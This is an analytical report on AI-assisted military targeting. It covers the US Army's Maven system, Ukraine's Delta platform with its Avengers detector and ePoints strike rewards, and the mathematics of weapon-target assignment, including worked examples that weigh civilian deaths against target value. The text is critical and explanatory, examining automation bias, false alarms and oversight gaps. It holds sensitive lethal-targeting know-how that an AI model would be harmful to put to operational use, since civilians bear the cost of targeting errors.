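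With Maven, the targeteer decides which of the boxes drawn by a model to accept, and also has to supervise the model. Soldiers in the Corps noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times they switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. They could notice these drops in accuracy because they still knew what a correct identification looked like.

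Joey Temple, a senior targeting officer with long experience in Iraq, at first refused even a demonstration. He changed his mind in August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, when he saw people moving on the ground and the routes of aircraft on a Maven screen. He still calls himself a sceptic and told Manson that some of his subordinates do not want to use the system. An experienced sceptic like Temple is probably the best person to supervise a recognition model, but his scepticism comes from years of doing the work without one.

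Carrying information from one system to the next is the task that has most clearly disappeared. Engineers and contractors took on connecting data feeds, building displays, and testing and retraining models, much of which had no equivalent in the old cell. The Army is now moving part of this work back to soldiers through courses in building Maven applications.

Some checks may have stopped. If analysts look only where the model has drawn a box, nobody searches the rest of the image. This matters for images that an analyst would previously have searched, but not for footage that nobody would have watched. Staff in the old cell could also telephone the analyst who reported a launcher and ask why he thought it was one. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an artillery targeter who accepted potential targets with little visibility into why the machine had flagged them, and said that the ability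 to cross-check was eroding. Her account comes from interviews, and no one has published a task-by-task comparison of the old and new cells.

### Six hours of training

In March 2026 the Army's training command at Fort Leavenworth was planning an eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said units were receiving Maven so fast that the Army had to train soldiers as quickly as it could (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). The Army's staff college was also adding Maven to the curriculum for mid-career officers. By June the basic course was down to six hours, according to *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), an article Clowser wrote for DVIDS, the US military's media service.

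| Course | Length |
|---|---|
| Overview for senior leaders | 2 hours |
| Basic operators | 6 hours |
| Basic builders | 40 hours |
| Advanced builders (in development) | 10 days |

The operator course teaches mapping and how to layer data on the map. Soldiers can also use a manual with 70 video lessons and a chatbot that answers questions about procedure. The builders' course teaches them to import data, transform it and turn it into applications for their own unit. Jacob Rodriguez, a trainer at Fort Bragg, says that commanders now ask for these data products and that many soldiers lack the skills to make them (DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026)).

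Six hours of training may be enough for someone who uses Maven to track supplies, as many of its more than 100,000 users probably do. Targeteers also have specialist training, which these courses do not replace. But the Army's descriptions of the Maven courses do not mention practice in spotting a wrong label or deciding when to switch a model off. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for specialised AI training for people who work with targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

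No public study appears to have tested whether targeteers lose skill after working with Maven. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reports a similar concern elsewhere in the Army, which is renewing its emphasis on rudimentary soldiering because GPS and radio may fail in a future war. Targeteers could face the same problem if the platform failed and they had to search images themselves. The loss of skill would probably be small among people of Temple's generation and larger among recruits who have only ever worked with images the platform had already marked. A simple test would be to give both groups unmarked images once a year and count what they find.

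### Forty-five seconds

The best-known estimate of a targeteer's pace comes from Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which Bloomberg Businessweek published in February 2024. An officer told her he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. Kraus quotes his description of the work from Manson's later book: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that he was an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first. That fits Temple, though neither account names him.

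The officer's estimate works out to 45 seconds per target with Maven and 120 without. He was estimating his own pace, and nobody appears to have timed him or counted his mistakes. Whether he lost thinking time depends on how he had used the 75 seconds that Maven saved. If Cukor's rough figure of 3 percent for analysis applied here, he had spent about 4 seconds thinking about each target and the rest searching for data, so with Maven he could think for longer and still finish in 45 seconds. But if the image and supporting data were already in front of him even without Maven, the faster pace cut his thinking time by more than half.

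A sign-off is also only one part of the review. Another analyst may have spent an hour on the target before it reached him, and the estimate of civilian harm, the lawyer's advice and the commander's decision may still follow. His 45 seconds are therefore not the time the Army takes to decide to kill someone. But the later steps rely on the identification being correct, so they do not guard against a mistake in it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

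The hourly rate probably describes a short burst of work. On the Corps' record day for Ukraine, which had 267 targets, one officer on an eight-hour shift could have spent 108 seconds on each. On a day with 70 targets, the officer could have spent almost seven minutes on each. The time pressure would come from the Army's larger ambition, which Probasco describes as 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

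### Time for judgment, or fewer pairs of eyes

Supporters of the smaller cell see most of the missing staff as people who fetched, copied and forwarded information. If so, the Army loses little by removing them. Jeffrey Chamberlain, a retired Army logistics officer, wants to use Maven to automate the writing of operations orders. He told DVIDS that this would free leaders from routine work so they could focus on planning, training and execution. The model can also detect things that people miss. Kraus reports that during one live American raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

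Critics reply that people who handled a target for routine reasons could still notice something wrong with it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that software that recommends targets may let people offload the decision about who lives or dies, and that the way it presents recommendations can incline them to accept. A second reviewer helps only if he forms his own opinion. Suppose 8 of 80 proposed targets are wrong and each reviewer catches three-quarters of the errors he sees. One reviewer lets 2 through on average. A second who checks independently reduces that to 0.5, but if he trusts the first reviewer's approval, it stays at 2.

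The correct reading for the Corps depends on what the absent staff used to do, and nobody has published a breakdown of the 2,000. Meeting the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would occupy 12 or 13 people full time at 45 seconds per decision. Having two people review each decision would require 25, more than the whole cell. At the officer's old pace of 120 seconds, even one reviewer per decision would require 33 people.

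If all 20 people only reviewed candidates and could dismiss 700 of the 1,000 in 10 seconds each, they would have about three and a half minutes for each of the remaining 300, enough for a second opinion. But this works only while most of the models' proposals are easy to reject. If better models left only 100 easy rejections, the time for each remaining candidate would fall to 79 seconds.

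## Ukraine's Delta software

The Ukrainian forces that received targets from the 18th Airborne Corps also have their own platform, Delta. It does much of what Maven does for the US armed forces, but drone crews and junior commanders use it too, on phones and tablets. Ukraine has used Delta in a large war since 2022, so the evidence about it comes from combat, although most of that evidence reaches the public through the ministry that owns the software.

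### From a volunteers' map to an official system

In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka flew reconnaissance drones in eastern Ukraine to help artillery hit Russian-backed separatists. The drones found targets, but the coordinates reached the gunners through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire. Co-founder Yaroslav Honchar gave this account in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts at the front. To solve the problem, the group developed a shared digital map on which one user could mark a target for all the others. NATO paid for the work, Honchar said, but for years the Ukrainian army preferred paper maps and radios.

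According to TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*, users of the early map entered sightings that nobody had properly verified, and commanders could not tell which of the marked vehicles were real. The developers later added satellite intelligence and about 350 surveillance cameras. In January 2021 the military leadership disbanded the unit that was building the system. Delta had about 50 registered users when Russia invaded in February 2022. Its developers moved the data to servers abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. Within a month Delta had thousands of users, and it now has more than 200,000.

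Ukraine's Defence Ministry took over Delta in 2023, and the defence forces formally adopted it in August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. A year later, Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal ordered all levels of the forces to use it as their single source for exchanging data (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*). Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* found no clear timetable for the change and noted that many soldiers also used Kropyva, a rival program. Ukrainian forces also use Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Germany is set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta, but without access to Ukraine's combat data, according to Mukhina's *Germany set to be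 first NATO country to use DELTA* (2026).

### The map, the video, the detector and the dispatcher

The map is still the centre of the system. Each marker opens a record with an image, a classification, a time and the name or handle of the person who reported the object, so that other users can ask that person about it. Soldiers add more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, according to CSIS. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of a Russian howitzer, which listed when it was first seen, how many times it had been attacked and by which units. The next crew can use that history to avoid sending a drone to attack a weapon that has already been destroyed.

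Vezha ("tower") collects live video from drones and ground cameras. A territorial defence battalion wrote it, and the ministry integrated it into Delta in 2024. Operators watch the streams and mark what they see directly on the map, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

Avengers, the recognition software that runs inside Vezha, searches the video for military equipment. Specialists label its training videos by hand, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains in *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. At the command post that the Times reporters visited, the screens showed green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces, a red one around a running Russian soldier, and orange ones where it was hard to tell friend from foe. The orange frames show an operator which objects need a closer look.

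Target Hub lets users turn marked objects into targets, rank them, assign them to units and see which ones a neighbouring unit is already dealing with, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions*. Target Hub also lists the friendly units available to attack. Ukraine's 8th Corps, an early user, compares it to a taxi app that sends the nearest free car. Choosing the nearest free unit is much simpler than solving the weapon-target assignment problem, the mathematical problem of distributing many weapons over many targets.

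Of these four parts, only Avengers depends on a recognition model. The other three mostly save time by showing everyone the same information at once.

### One vehicle on another crew's video

Andreasen's Modern War Institute article describes how a detection moves through the system. Suppose the vehicle is the lorry with the missile launcher, now driving near the Ukrainian front. An operator has opened thirty feeds in Vezha from drone crews flying over or near the operator's area. Avengers flags a probable vehicle in the video from a neighbouring unit's drone.

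The operator looks at the video and labels the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer", or just as "car" or "unknown". The operator then publishes the object to a layer, a set of map objects that authorised users can see, and nobody has to retype the coordinates.

From this point several people can work at the same time. The drone crew keeps its camera on the lorry while an analyst refines the identification, and a strike crew checks whether it has the range, the explosive charge and the time to attack. In the usual American sequence, many of these tasks are done one after another.

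The lorry is in the unit's own area, and the local commander has already delegated the authority to strike such a target, so the strike crew can launch without asking a higher headquarters. If the first drone misses, other units can try. At the command post the Times reporters visited, for example, the duty officer sent the location and a video of a failed attack to drone teams from two other units.

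People still decide what the object is and whether to attack it, but with delegated authority a higher commander does not have to approve the strike separately. Andreasen does not say how long these two decisions take, and he mentions neither a lawyer nor an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst can correct the classification while the drone is in the air, but the correction helps only if the pilot sees it before impact.

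### Three clocks

Ukrainian officials and officers make three different claims about how much faster strikes have become.

The most precise estimate comes from a battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps, whom Méheut and Konovalova interviewed. He said that artillery used to take at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and now takes three to five. Both figures cover the same interval and type of weapon, so the comparison is fair. However, they are one officer's estimates, and they leave out the search for the target and the flight of the shell.

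In a second claim, Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, said that Delta had cut a process of up to 72 hours to about two minutes. *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Low, 2025) reposts the Business Insider article that reported this. The two minutes run from detecting a target to relaying the data for a strike and do not include the strike itself, despite the headline. Myronenko said that a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, can reach a target in as little as three minutes, while some long-range weapons need 30 minutes or several hours of preparation. A very fast FPV strike would therefore take about five minutes from detection.

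Before Target Hub, assigning a strike to a unit meant writing a report, sending it up the chain of command and waiting for a decision, sometimes for three days. After a two-month trial in combat, the 8th Corps said this took minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*.

| Reported by | Start | End | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Méheut and Konovalova, citing a battalion officer | Unit reports a position | First artillery rounds fired | At least 20 min | 3–5 min |
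| Low, citing Myronenko | Target detected | Data relayed for a strike | Up to 72 hours | About 2 min |
| Euromaidan Press, citing the 8th Corps | Target reported | Strike unit receives its order | Up to 3 days | Minutes |

The two larger claims overstate the usual improvement because they compare the slowest old cases with ordinary new ones. The artillery officer's figures imply a cut of 75 to 85 percent, which is a more credible estimate of what a front-line unit gained.

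Retelling has made the intervals even less clear. On the day the Times published its article, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied the artillery figure to drones and measured it from detection. The Times article also describes a zone in which anything that moves can be hit "within seconds", which could only be true where an armed drone is already overhead.

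A ready howitzer can fire within a few minutes of receiving a command, according to Myronenko. If the gun crew needs two of the three to five minutes, everyone else has one to three minutes to check the report, choose the gun and give the order.

### Authority given in advance

Myronenko's baseline is the time before Delta existed, while the 8th Corps' is the time before Target Hub, when the corps presumably already had Delta's map. If both accounts are right, a sighting could appear on every screen in two minutes and then wait days for a decision.

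A better recognition model would hardly help in that situation. If Avengers saves an analyst ten minutes of searching, it shortens a three-day wait by about 0.2 percent. But once local commanders can decide for themselves and the rest of the process takes five minutes, ten minutes of searching would triple the total. The AI therefore becomes valuable once delegation has removed the wait for approval.

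Andreasen reports that Ukrainian forces delegate much of the authority to attack to the lowest level able to act. Senior commanders set priorities, boundaries and restrictions beforehand, and can watch and redirect the effort. Euromaidan Press describes a more hesitant army, in which junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in El HuffPost's *Así ve Ucrania a Rusia en tiempo real con Delta* said that units in the same sector now see the same data without going through the chain of command, but he complained of leftover Soviet habits. Practice probably varies widely between units.

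CEPA reports that ten Ukrainian drone specialists joined Estonian units with Delta for a 2025 exercise in Estonia, where the drone forces carried out simulated strikes that eliminated two battalions in a day. One of the Ukrainians credited AI with finding the vehicles quickly, and Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka said the speed of decision-making had surprised the allies. The Ukrainians also had years of combat experience, and the exercise does not show how much of the result was due to that rather than the technology.

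A drawback of delegation is that the commander approves a category of target in advance, without seeing the particular target. The person who classifies the object on the video then decides whether it belongs to that category. Publishing the label "launcher" to the map can therefore have almost the same effect as approving a strike, and the person who publishes it may belong to another unit and not know what will follow.

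### Seventy percent and 2.2 seconds

In *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, its 2025 report from a conference in London, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that the Avengers platform could identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* still quoted these figures in October 2026.

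Taken at face value, the 70% figure is a detection rate, meaning that Avengers finds 700 of every 1,000 vehicles visible in the video. That is useful when nobody has time to watch most of the footage. The 2.2 seconds is the time the software takes to find one object. It excludes the person's review and everything that happens afterwards.

Neither figure measures how often Avengers flags something that is not enemy equipment. 700 correct detections could come with 100 false alarms, which would make seven in eight alerts correct, or with 7,000, which would make only one in eleven correct. Operators who see ten wrong alerts for every correct one may stop looking carefully or switch the alerts off.

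False alarms matter because there is so much video. The ministry says that drones along the front produce more than 50,000 streams a month. One false alarm per stream would give more than 50,000 false alarms a month, about as many as the total detections the ministry was reporting in 2024. It put that total at 12,000 a week in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*.

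Two months after Shmyhal's order, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* that updates had significantly reduced false detections and repeated alerts on stationary objects, but it gave no rates from before or after the updates. It also called the 70 percent an "accuracy rate", which could mean something different from the share of visible vehicles found. The ministry declined to give Reuters reporter Hunder information about Avengers for his December 2024 article on Ukraine's military AI.

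In *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an article on Digital State UA, the ministry claims that Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or low light. But in its update after the order, the ministry said it was still working on detection at night, and in 2024 it was still training the model on tanks hidden in forests. It has not broken down the 70 percent by weather, light or camouflage, and a completely hidden vehicle does not count as visible.

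The figures cover equipment, but the war has moved towards attacks on people. The red frame around the running soldier shows that software connected to Delta now marks individuals, but the ministry has published no detection rate for them.

### Old markers and hand-flown drones

A correct detection can still lead to a bad strike if it is out of date. A detected lorry may have left, and another vehicle may have parked in its place. Andreasen warns that a stale coordinate or a weak identification can send a perfectly functional drone to the wrong place. Delta's records carry timestamps, so a crew can check how old a sighting is. Andreasen advises the US Army to train with stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys, and to prepare for losing its connection to the cloud.

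Automation has advanced least in the last seconds of an attack. Some drones can lock on to an object in the camera image and follow it without further steering, which helps when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. But Andreasen found that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to fly the final approach by hand because they hit the target more often. A pilot can change the aim point, follow a vehicle that turns behind a tree, and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong thing.

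Manual flight also lets the pilot break off an attack. The laws of war forbid attacking soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and a pilot may recognize such a soldier only when the drone is close. If the link fails and the drone keeps flying toward the target it has locked onto, the pilot can no longer call it off.

### Points for hits

Delta also records the results of strikes. In the two months after the order, the ministry counted more than 130,000 enemy targets that the system had verified as destroyed or damaged, or about 2,100 a day. A quarter of them were people. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) gives 820,000 targets hit in 2025, or about 2,250 a day. The daily rates are consistent, but both totals come from the ministry.

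Units have a strong reason to report their hits because a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus awards them "ePoints" for confirmed results, which they can spend on drones and other equipment in an online government shop. They had ordered goods worth 14 billion hryvnias this way since the start of 2026, according to an update from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026).

Each claimed hit needs at least two supporting videos, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In one case, an attack drone filmed a soldier until impact, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body. Such videos are good evidence that the weapon hit somebody or something, but they reveal much less about mistakes, because a crew earns nothing by submitting a strike on the wrong car. The count of verified hits therefore cannot be used to calculate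 an error rate. Emil Kastehelmi, a Finnish military analyst, adds that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded.

The ministry changes the point values as its priorities change. Mykhailo Fedorov, later defence minister, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills* that raising the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six doubled the number killed within a month. He did not rule out other causes, such as more Russian assaults or better reporting by crews. The reward later rose to 12, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*. Janes lists 40 points for destroying a tank, but a drone commander told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank earned eight points and killing a drone pilot earned 25. The full list is secret, so it is unclear which values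 applied when.

A change in the values can redirect a unit without any order. In this example the points are from the published reports, but the chances of success are invented:

| Target | Points | Chance of success per drone | Expected points per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Infantryman at the old value | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Infantryman at the new value | 12 | 50% | 6 |

A crew that wanted the most points would send its drone at the tank under the old value and at the soldier under the new one, even if the tank were the greater danger to nearby troops.

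The points scheme can serve the commander's purpose. Low (2026), a repost of another Business Insider article, reports that the scheme has moved crews away from whatever was in front of them and towards harder targets, some more than 100 kilometres behind the front. Reconnaissance units now earn points for finding targets more than 20 kilometres beyond the line, with a bonus if somebody confirms a hit. The bonus gives them a reason to report accurately, though the points for finding a target could encourage them to report doubtful sightings.

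None of the published values is for rejecting a target, so a crew that spends ten minutes of flying time watching a vehicle and decides it is probably civilian earns nothing. The Guardian also reports that Ukraine rewards the use of drones whose AI recommends targets and controls the last moments of the attack. Crews may therefore have a reason to use these drones even when a skilled pilot would do better flying manually.

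### Fields and towns

Delta's short detection-to-strike times come mostly from a front where military targets are relatively easy to identify. The contested strip between the armies is now about 30 to 40 kilometres wide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A howitzer in a field there is a military objective by its nature, and there may be no civilians nearby. An operator can reasonably classify it in seconds.

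An observer can learn much less in the same few seconds among houses. A car may carry soldiers or a family, and a building's shape does not show who is inside. Someone may have to watch for hours to find out, which would make it impossible to strike within three minutes of detection.

The same detector also makes more harmful mistakes in a town, because there are more civilian vehicles for it to mislabel. Suppose it flags 70 percent of military vehicles, the rate the ministry gives for Avengers, and wrongly flags 4 percent of civilian ones, a rate invented for this example.

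| | Near the front | In a town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 950 | 50 |
| Civilian vehicles | 50 | 950 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 665 | 35 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 2 | 38 |
| Civilian share of all flagged vehicles | 0.3% | 52% |

An operator who accepted every alert would seldom endanger a civilian vehicle near the front, but in the town more than half of the accepted targets would be civilian. An operator who learned to trust the alerts at the front would therefore be badly prepared for the town.

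The points scheme could make this difference more important, since it encourages attacks far behind the front, where more civilians live. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports that the ministry also plans to make the reward depend on the strike's range. Long-range weapons do take longer to prepare, which gives commanders time for checks if they use it.

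Foreign armies will face the same problem if they train their models on Ukraine's data. Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 for access to the Avengers database and is considering using the data to identify targets, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Before using a model trained on this data in a city, Britain would need to test how often the model mistakes an ordinary van for a military vehicle.

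## Assigning weapons to targets

After an operator approves a target, someone has to decide what to attack it with. Maven ranks aircraft and other weapons, and Delta's Target Hub lists available units. Assigning weapons to targets is part of planning an attack, and software can do much of that work before a person sees anything. Armed forces describe such software as advisory because a person still gives the order.

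In operations research, the mathematical problem of deciding which weapons to use against which targets is called the weapon-target assignment problem. A force with a limited stock of weapons wants to do as much damage as possible to several targets, none of which it can be certain of destroying. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, count a 1958 paper by Manne among the foundations of the field.

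### The formula

In the static version of the problem, the force fires everything at once and cannot adjust afterwards. The task is to

**minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ**

while keeping Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every type of weapon j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i and j | A target and a type of weapon |
| Vᵢ | The value to the attacker of destroying target i |
| pᵢⱼ | The chance that one weapon of type j destroys target i |
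| xᵢⱼ | How many weapons of type j to fire at target i (a whole number, possibly zero) |
| Dⱼ | How many weapons of type j the force has |
| Σᵢ | Add up over all targets |
| Πⱼ | Multiply over all types of weapon |

If two weapons each have a 50% chance of destroying a target, both fail a quarter of the time, so a target worth 10 has an expected remaining value of 2.5 after two shots. The formula adds up the expected remaining values of all the targets, and the solution is the set of numbers xᵢⱼ that minimises the total. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) formulates the same problem as maximising expected damage and applies it to defence against air attacks.

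Multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the weapons fail independently. If two missiles rely on the same wrong coordinates, both will miss, yet adding the second missile still raises the calculated chance of a hit.

The basic formula also leaves out the cost of weapons. Any extra weapon with some chance of success lowers the total, so the best plan uses the whole stock. Norkin discusses a version that adds the cost of each weapon. Software using it can recommend keeping a missile that costs more than the value of the damage it would probably do.

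### Three missiles and two targets

Suppose that the lorry with the missile launcher is worth 10 to the commander and a radar is worth 6. A battery has three identical missiles, each with a 0.5 chance of destroying whichever target it is aimed at. The battery can divide them in four ways:

| Missiles at the lorry | Missiles at the radar | Value left if the radar is worth 6 | Value left if the radar is worth 12 |
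|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 | 13.25 |
| 2 | 1 | **5.5** | 8.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 | **8.0** |
| 0 | 3 | 10.75 | 11.5 |

If the radar's value is 6, the best plan sends two missiles at the lorry and one at the radar. If its value rises to 12, perhaps because friendly aircraft have to fly past it tomorrow, the best plan sends one at the lorry and two at the radar, even though the missiles, the targets and the chances of a hit don't change.

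Whoever sets the values therefore makes the judgment, before any operator sees a recommendation. An operator who reads "two missiles for the lorry, one for the radar" can check the range and flight time without learning that the recommendation depends on values of 10 and 6. Someone may have entered those numbers weeks earlier for a different operation.

The values often don't have to be precise. In this example, the first plan is best for any radar value between 2.5 and 10, so the staff could choose 5 or 7 and get the same plan. They only need to be sure that the radar is worth less than the lorry. Software could show, next to its recommendation, the radar value at which a different plan becomes best. An operator could then object to the recommendation without doing any mathematics.

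The best plan also depends on the goal. Norkin also considers maximising the chance of destroying every target, in which case the targets' values no longer matter and the two middle plans tie at 37.5 percent. A commander can also set a high minimum chance of destroying one target. Requiring at least 85 percent for the lorry would take all three missiles and leave none for the radar.

Armed forces rank and score targets. Klare reports that Maven, combined with Claude, could list targets and rank them by strategic importance, but he does not explain how the software ranks a radar station against a senior commander. Ukraine's ePoints system assigns point values to targets, but the points are rewards for crews.

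### Civilian harm as a cost or a limit

The formula does not account for people near the target. If a missile destroys the lorry and kills a family next to it, the total is the same as if it had killed nobody. Civilian harm affects the plan only if somebody adds it as a penalty or a constraint.

Suppose the lorry has stopped in a town, where each missile fired at it kills one civilian on average. The radar is alone in a field and is again worth 6. The last column of the table subtracts 3 points for each expected death, a penalty invented for this example.

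| Missiles at lorry / radar | Value left | Expected civilian deaths | Total with deaths at 3 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 7.25 | 3 | 16.25 |
| 2 / 1 | **5.5** | 2 | 11.5 |
| 1 / 2 | 6.5 | 1 | **9.5** |
| 0 / 3 | 10.75 | 0 | 10.75 |

If deaths carry no penalty, the original plan is still the best. If each death subtracts 3 points, the best plan sends one missile to the lorry and two to the radar. With any penalty above 4.25 points, the software assigns no missiles to the lorry. Somebody has to choose the penalty, and the law of war does not specify one. With any fixed penalty, a valuable enough target can outweigh any number of deaths.

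A constraint instead rules out certain plans. The simplest is the no-strike list, which sets the number of weapons for a listed site to zero. A limit on expected deaths rules out every plan that exceeds it, much as the Pentagon's former casualty cut-off sent such strikes up for review. Within the limit, deaths don't affect which plan the software chooses. With a limit of two, it would again choose two missiles for the lorry, which adds a second expected death compared with the next plan and reduces the remaining value by only one point.

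Planners can also keep the two quantities separate. For the cost of weapons, Norkin describes solving the problem repeatedly with different budgets and showing the decision-maker the best result for each. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) likewise treats surviving targets and weapons used as separate goals. The same method would work for civilian deaths. A commander who saw the middle columns of the table could ask whether one more point of military value justifies a second death, which is close to the judgment that the rule of proportionality requires. The commander can't see this trade-off if the software shows only the plan with the lowest total.

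### Solving large problems

The example has four possible plans, so anyone can compare them by hand. With 20 different weapons, each assigned to one of 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶ plans. A computer that checked a billion plans per second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the weapon-target assignment problem is NP-complete. Strictly, their result applies to the yes-or-no question of whether any plan keeps the expected value of the surviving targets within a given limit. Anyone can check a proposed plan quickly by multiplying and adding, but nobody knows a method that finds such a plan quickly in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, because it would also provide a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

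The proof concerns the worst case, and many cases are much easier. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), which is mainly about dividing dangerous objects among handlers, gives an efficient way to get as close as desired to the best plan when the number of targets is fixed. If there are as many interceptors as targets and each target gets exactly one, the problem becomes linear. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) notes that an older technique, the Hungarian method, then finds the exact optimum. Its running time grows with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the number of interceptors and targets makes it take about eight times as long.

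Exact methods for the general problem avoid listing all the plans. Norkin takes logarithms, which turns the multiplication of failure chances into addition. Each missile in the example adds 0.69 to its target's score, and the target's remaining value falls along a smooth curve as the score rises. Norkin replaces that curve with short straight lines, once just below it and once just above. Standard software for linear problems with whole numbers can solve both versions. The true optimum lies between the two answers, and shorter lines bring them closer together.

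A greedy rule is faster. It assigns one weapon at a time, always where that weapon removes the most remaining value. In the first example it sends a missile at the lorry (a gain of 5), then one at the radar (3), then another at the lorry (2.5), and arrives at the best plan. With identical weapons it always does, because each further shot at the same target gains less than the one before. With different weapons it can go badly wrong. Take two targets worth 10 each and these chances of success:

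| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weapon B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The greedy rule assigns A to target 1 for a gain of 9. B then goes to target 2, which it can hardly damage, and the total left is 10. The best plan assigns A to target 2 and B to target 1, and the total left is 4. Greedy rules are still popular because they are quick and easy to distribute across many machines. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes a greedy rule for agents that have to agree on an assignment with little communication.

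Heuristics search for a good plan but don't guarantee the best one. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites genetic algorithms, which combine and alter promising plans over many generations, and a search modelled on ant colonies. *Fully Tensorized* runs an evolutionary search on graphics processors, on the grounds that commanders typically need an answer within a few seconds.

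A learned policy is a model, trained on many simulated engagements, that turns a new situation directly into an assignment. It can produce the assignment almost at once, but it usually comes with no guarantee and may fail in situations unlike its training. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* uses a language model to direct the assignment as the situation changes.

The person who approves a plan can quickly check what it would leave standing, but the problem is too hard for them to confirm by hand that no better plan exists. Software could use Norkin's upper and lower bounds to report how far its plan might be from the optimum.

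### Firing in rounds

In the dynamic version, the force fires some weapons and checks the result before deciding how to use the rest. In the first example, with the radar worth 6, the battery could fire one missile at each target, then fire the third at the lorry if it has survived, or otherwise at the radar if that has survived. The expected value left is then 4.75, compared with 5.5 when the battery fires all three missiles at once. If it fires one missile at a time and checks the result after each shot, the expected value left falls to 4.25.

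Checking the result of each shot before firing again avoids wasting missiles on wreckage, but it takes time, and a target such as a lorry may drive off between shots. The pause also gives an operator a chance to notice that the first missile hit the wrong vehicle. A force that fires all its missiles in one salvo saves time but loses both advantages.

Chen and colleagues study a defensive version, in which a ship or base faces several incoming threats and can fire a fixed number of interceptors per round. Some threats are harder to stop than others, and the defender learns only at the end of each round which ones have survived. They compare three goals: clearing all the threats as quickly as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and wasting as few interceptors as possible before the deadline.

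The best policy depends on the goal, but a simple rule does well. It spreads the interceptors evenly over the remaining threats, regardless of their difficulty. Chen and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for all three goals when the threats are equally difficult or when the defender has only two interceptors per round. If the number of interceptors grows at least in proportion to the number of threats, the rule is at most a fixed number of rounds slower than the best policy. Greedy rules that account for difficulty did better in simulations with threats of varying difficulty, but they need reliable estimates of it.

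The model also requires the defender to fire every available interceptor in every round. That makes sense for a ship under missile attack, which has to stop every threat. But a commander choosing targets for an attack may want to hold fire, and software built on this model could never recommend that.

### What is public about Maven and Delta

Neither platform necessarily solves the assignment formula. CSIS describes Maven's recommender as ranking assets "for a given strike", and Klare says it generates a course of action that includes the direction of attack and the munitions.

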